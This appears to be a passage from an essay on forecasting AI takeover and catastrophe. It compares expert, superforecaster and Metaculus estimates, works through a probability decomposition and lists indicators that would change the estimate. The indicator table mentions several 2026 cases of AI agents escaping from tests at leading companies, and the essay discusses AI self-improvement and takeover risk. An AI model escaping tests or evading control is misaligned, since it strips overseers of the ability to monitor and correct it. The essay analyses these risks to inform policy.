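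Takeover is a claim of this last kind, about what AI systems and people would do to each other. Someone who has forecast benchmarks well for several years has earned trust on the next benchmark, but has hardly been tested on that claim. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel every month. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one round, which concerned AI's effect on AI research itself. The panel's forecasts will start to reduce that shortage as they resolve, but many will resolve too late to help judge a forecast that covers the next three years.

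## Putting a probability on the claim and saying what would change it

In January 2026, Dnes.bg published a Bulgarian news article titled *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* ("The destruction of humanity by artificial intelligence is postponed"). Kokotajlo and his co-authors had just moved their forecast for AI that codes on its own from 2027 to the early 2030s, but they had given no date for the destruction of humanity.

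The headline combined forecasts of three different things: when AI reaches some capability, whether progress then accelerates, and whether a catastrophe follows by a certain date. A forecaster who expects superhuman AI in 2027 can think catastrophe much less likely than one who expects it in 2045. The word "timelines" is also ambiguous. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists six events that people use it for, from the first AI with a particular ability to the death of everyone.

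### When a capability arrives

The Forecasting Research Institute announced its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in November 2025, with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which participants answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The panel counts a commercial AI system as AGI if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

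The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047. Because the experts' 2050 date assumes agreement before 2100, the overall chance by 2050 is 80% times 50%, or about 40%. It passes 50% around 2057.

The question is also about what panellists will agree on, which is not quite the same as what will exist. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an earlier report after an error involving a similarly framed question.

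Definitions matter even more in the large 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different wordings of the same question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900).

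The AI Futures Project expects much more, much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All six authors think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a 2027 arrival below 50%, "but not so far under".

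The AI Futures Project's dates have shifted by years in both directions. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, Lifland's median had moved three years earlier. A simpler model by Thomas Kwa, which METR published in February, forecast that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

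| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
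| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | 2032 |
| Kwa's model | February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

### Whether progress then accelerates

METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the project's new dates. METR's central figures imply that AI now multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance of reaching that factor by November. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

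The project's simplest method assumes the recent pace continues without accelerating, and it forecasts a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Employees' reports of how much AI helps them point to mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on automated work point to late 2027. In the project's full model, automation speeds up further automation. Keeping only its simulations that match a factor of 1.7 today gives a median of February 2027. The feedback from automation therefore brings the forecast forward by at most seven months compared with the simplest method.

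Feedback matters more for what happens afterwards. The authors give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, within months of the superhuman researcher. The methods are less independent than they look, because most use METR's estimate or Anthropic's measurements of itself. If Anthropic's progress made a one-off jump, as Ord suspects, most will be wrong for the same reason.

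Researchers outside this circle are divided. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online survey of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October. Asked when AI could improve itself with little human help, 26% said it already can, 21% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 3% said it never would. Even METR, which saw Anthropic's records, found few fully autonomous contributions to research, so the 26% probably meant a weaker form of self-improvement.

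### Whether a catastrophe follows

The longest record of forecasts on this question starts with a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.1%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

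The organisers had asked participants to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual. The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it, but the two groups still disagreed strongly at the end (*Forecasting Research Institute's Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*).

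LEAP asked about the same kind of catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. According to insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the median expert put the probability at 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.1% and 2.4%. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 is ten times the 0.01% that superforecasters gave in 2022. The experts' figure for 2100 is lower than the earlier 12%, but the institute had recruited a different and broader group, so the drop may not reflect a change of opinion.

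People who work on AI safety often give higher numbers. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety research teams, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that in one survey, the median AI researcher gave about a 10% chance of AI killing "us all". The survey's question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording.

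Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a newer survey in which the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts whether advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the probability at 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and some thought nobody knew enough to give a figure.

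| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people | 2100 | 2.1% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people | 2030 / 2100 | 0.3% / 5% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people | 2030 / 2100 | 0.1% / 2.4% |
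| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Nordic researchers, 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of control | 2050 | From low to 60–80%; some gave none |

Survey answers given in words are harder to use than numbers. In the Cybernews survey, 30% of respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Someone who gives catastrophe a 1% chance could honestly choose either answer.

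### Why the groups differ

Forecasters who agree on the evidence can still disagree about the risk if they started from different probabilities. Suppose one person starts at 0.1% and another at 10%, and both think METR's report is three times as likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Each should triple their odds, which takes the first to 0.3% and the second to 25%. The gap between them grows from about 10 percentage points to about 25, even though both updated equally on the report. This may be one reason why forecasters in the tournament converged so little.

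They also give different weight to trends. LEAP's experts expected the 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling every seven months. But their median date for 80% success on eight-hour tasks was 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes 1.2 doublings, so the two answers imply that each doubling after 2026 will take at least 29 months. If they had extended the seven-month pace, they would have answered 2027. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of three hours and six minutes.

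Such a slowdown is possible, and experts may have had reasons to expect one. But the forecasts from the AI Futures Project and LEAP's experts already differ on this point, before the question of catastrophe comes up.

The remaining difference is over what happens once AI is very capable and what counts as a catastrophe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' median chance of a catastrophe in two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, their median is 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, their median is 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. Christiano's estimate of about 50% for the fastest development is far higher, but it was for AI takeover, which need not kill 10% of humanity. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before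 that many people died.

Probability estimates also depend on who is asked. Mother Jones describes the people who mainly fear extinction from AI as "a small world", and reports that even most of them expect extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. In such a small group, ten similar estimates may reflect only two or three independent judgments.

### A worked example

A forecaster can combine these judgments by dividing the future into cases. If wᵢ is the probability of case i and pᵢ is the chance of catastrophe in that case, the total is

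P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

The overall risk is each case's probability multiplied by its risk, added up across all the cases. The numbers in the next table are all invented and concern a catastrophe before the end of 2030.

| What the trend does | Probability | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | 40% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Continues | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Accelerates | 20% | 15% | 3.0% |
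| Total | 100% | | 3.4% |

Acceleration contributes almost nine tenths of the total risk. An optimist would consider it the least likely of the three cases, while a pessimist might consider it the most likely. Doubling the risk of catastrophe assumed for a slowing trend barely changes the total. Doubling it for a continuing trend raises the total to 3.8%, and doubling it for an accelerating trend raises the total to 6.4%.

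Doubling is a crude test because some inputs are much more uncertain than others. The probability of acceleration could reasonably be anywhere from 5% to 60%, which gives a total of 1.3% to 9.2% if the other two cases share the remainder equally. The chance of catastrophe given acceleration might be as low as the LEAP experts' 1% or as high as 50%, which gives a total of 0.6% to 10.4%. This second input changes the total most, and trend data are least useful for estimating it.

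Evidence about the claim has to come from the steps between capability and harm. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, says he thinks an attempt to make an AI-designed pathogen would probably fail. Every step has to go right, and if that were easy, drug design would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much smarter AI could trick people into doing the laboratory work. Xing's objection lowers the estimate for catastrophe through pathogens, but doesn't address other routes.

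LEAP's answers have a similar structure. If its two scenarios were the only possibilities, the experts' overall 0.3% by 2030 would imply about a 24% chance of rapid progress. This figure is rough because medians don't combine exactly. It suggests that the typical expert takes rapid progress seriously, and that their total is low mostly because they expect people to survive it.

### Whether to state a number

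Critics object that any such total is false precision. Christiano himself told his audience that a takeover has no reference class. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, calls 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), but also says that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

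The probability estimate can depend heavily on the choice of reference class. When something has never happened, a standard starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next case will have the outcome if none of n similar cases did. Someone who counts 20 inventions as important as AI, none of which killed a tenth of humanity, gets 4.5%, while someone who counts 200 gets 0.5%. There is no way to tell from the history of technology which list is right, and someone who thinks of AI as a new species rather than an invention would use neither.

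Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raises a different objection to the claims of extinction. Scripps News quotes her saying that scientific claims "require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". A single probability of catastrophe is hard to test, because a catastrophe might leave nobody to check the forecast, and a safe outcome barely distinguishes a 10% forecast from a 1% forecast. If 2030 passes safely, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second had given it 99%, so the result favours the second by a factor of only 1.1.

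A probability is clearer than a phrase like "high risk", which can mean 5% to one listener and 60% to another, so that people can argue for an hour without knowing whether they disagree. Numbers also expose inconsistencies, such as when someone gives a higher probability of catastrophe within one year than within three. Even if a government refuses to state a probability, its decisions imply one. If it spends nothing on a danger that could kill millions, it is acting as though the probability were very low.

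A range of probabilities is useful only with an explanation of its ends. "Between 1% and 10%" could mean that the forecaster has two theories and can't choose between them, or that a group of people disagreed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts' uncertainty about their own answers and disagreement between experts each account for roughly half the variation.

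Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of debating precise probabilities. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. This is good advice for deciding what to prepare for, but it doesn't settle how much to spend, because no budget can cover every conceivable disaster. The most defensible practice is to name the event, the deadline and the conditions, and to publish the inputs along with the total, as in the worked example, so that readers can replace the inputs they reject. This also answers most of Khlaaf's objection, because people can test several of the inputs long before 2030.

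### What would change the estimate

Before results come in, forecasters should decide which observations would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues propose reconsidering a forecast of slow progress if AI either completes software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. The table adds other triggers, and its thresholds are judgment calls. For OpenAI's agents and Claude's share of research, both thresholds are above the latest figure. These percentages have been rising fast, so a much slower rise would be a reason to lower the estimate. The figure for Anthropic's index comes from 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), which reports that yearly gains rose from about 15 points to about 29. The rating of GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a personal blog (The Random Archivist, in *2027*), so it is worth checking against OpenAI's own documents.

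| What to watch | Latest figure | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained per year on Anthropic's capability index | About 29 | Over 40 during 2027 | Under 20 during 2027 |
| Doubling time of METR's time horizon | 3.6 months | Under 3 months by December 2027 | Over 7 months by December 2027 |
| Success of OpenAI's agents on its own research tasks of 4–8 hours | 35% (October 2026) | Over 80% by October 2027 | Under 50% by October 2027 |
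| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | 26% (August 2026) | Over 50% by August 2027, with outside checks | Under 35% by August 2027 |
| OpenAI's rating of its models for AI self-improvement | "High" (November 2026) | "Critical" by December 2027 | Still "High" in December 2028 |
| AI agents escaping from tests at leading companies | Several cases in 2026 | A case in 2027 that nobody notices for a week | No case in 2027, confirmed by outside evaluators |
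| Safety restrictions on releases by the US, the UK or the EU | Experts give 25% by 2028 | None by December 2028 | At least one by December 2028 |

The first five rows mainly concern the probability of acceleration, and the last two concern the probability that acceleration ends in catastrophe. Research tasks inside companies are especially worth watching. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts predict AI will complete tasks next year that would take people years. If those forecasts are right, AI should soon succeed almost every time at tasks that take people a few hours.

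A result should move the estimate more when its probability differs more between the scenarios. Suppose a gain of more than 40 index points in 2027 has a 60% chance if progress accelerates, 10% if the trend continues and 2% if it slows. Seeing that gain would raise the probability of acceleration in the worked example from 20% to 71%, and the total risk from 3.4% to 11%. Without it, the probability of acceleration would fall to about 10% and the total risk to 1.9%. Publishing both sets of updated estimates in advance makes it harder for a forecaster to explain away the result later.

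Some reassuring observations are only weak evidence. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, would happen by 2031. Together, these estimates imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. Even a worried expert should expect five years without one, so those years would lower the estimate only slightly.

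### Acting before certainty

Waiting until the probability is settled is also a decision, and it can be the more expensive one. If p is the probability of a catastrophe, L the number of deaths it would cause, s the share of the risk that a precaution removes, and C the deaths that the precaution itself causes, then the precaution saves lives on average when

p · s · L > C

The expected benefit of a precaution is the chance of the disaster multiplied by its size and by the share of the risk the precaution removes. This can be compared with the precaution's cost. A disaster that killed a tenth of the world's population would kill about 830 million people. A precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would save 83,000 lives on average at the superforecasters' 0.1% by 2030, about 250,000 at the experts' 0.3%, and 2.8 million at the invented 3.4%. According to insider.gr's summary, the researcher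 Molly Kinder observes that societies regularly go to great lengths to avoid dangers that are much less likely and much less harmful.

The calculation also shows when a precaution would be a mistake. Suppose a year's delay in AI development removed a tenth of the risk but held back medical advances that would have saved a million people. The delay would be worth it only if p were above 1.2%, so it would be justified at 3.4% but not at either of the LEAP medians. The dispute over p matters most for measures with large downsides, like this one. For a measure with small downsides, such as outside inspection of the most capable models, even the lowest estimate in the table may be enough to justify it.

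At any of these probabilities, an alarm will most likely be false, meaning that no catastrophe would have happened even without it. The harm done by false alarms therefore deserves as much care as the harm done by delay. TVW reports that sceptics particularly fear that alarms will draw attention away from harms AI already causes and lead to rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. LeCun considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because he expects AI to filter the information that people receive. A government that monitors and licenses all advanced AI would be a step toward centralized control.

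The usual objection to this kind of reasoning is that it can justify any alarm, however small p is, if L is large enough. Someone who counts all future generations might put the loss at a million billion lives, and then even a one-in-a-billion chance counts for as much as a million certain deaths. A rival could claim with equal confidence that slowing AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to permanent tyranny. The same formula would then support the opposite policy, so it couldn't be used to choose between the two.

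The objection is decisive against alarms that rest only on the size of the imagined loss. It has less force here, because the case for cheap precautions holds even with a loss of 10% of humanity and the estimates of forecasters who are not especially worried. The objection also suggests three conditions for taking an alarm seriously. Its supporters should describe how the harm would happen, name results that would lower their estimate, and assess the dangers of their remedy by the same method. For instance, LEAP's experts gave a roughly 25% chance that rapid AI progress would be accompanied by two more of the largest democracies becoming authoritarian by 2040, so any plan to put AI under central control has to account for who might be in charge.

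These conditions favour measures that a government can reverse. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown, so that the option exists if it is needed. It doesn't call for an immediate slowdown. Building the tools costs far less than using them, though a sceptic can fairly reply that governments tend to use the powers they have.

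Mowshowitz adds that any such plan should work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. A five-year research programme on control methods would finish too late if it did, and an emergency ban that nobody could sustain into 2029 would end too early if it came later. A law passed now could work in both cases if it let regulators halt the largest training runs once one of the thresholds was crossed, and if it expired after three years unless the legislature renewed it.
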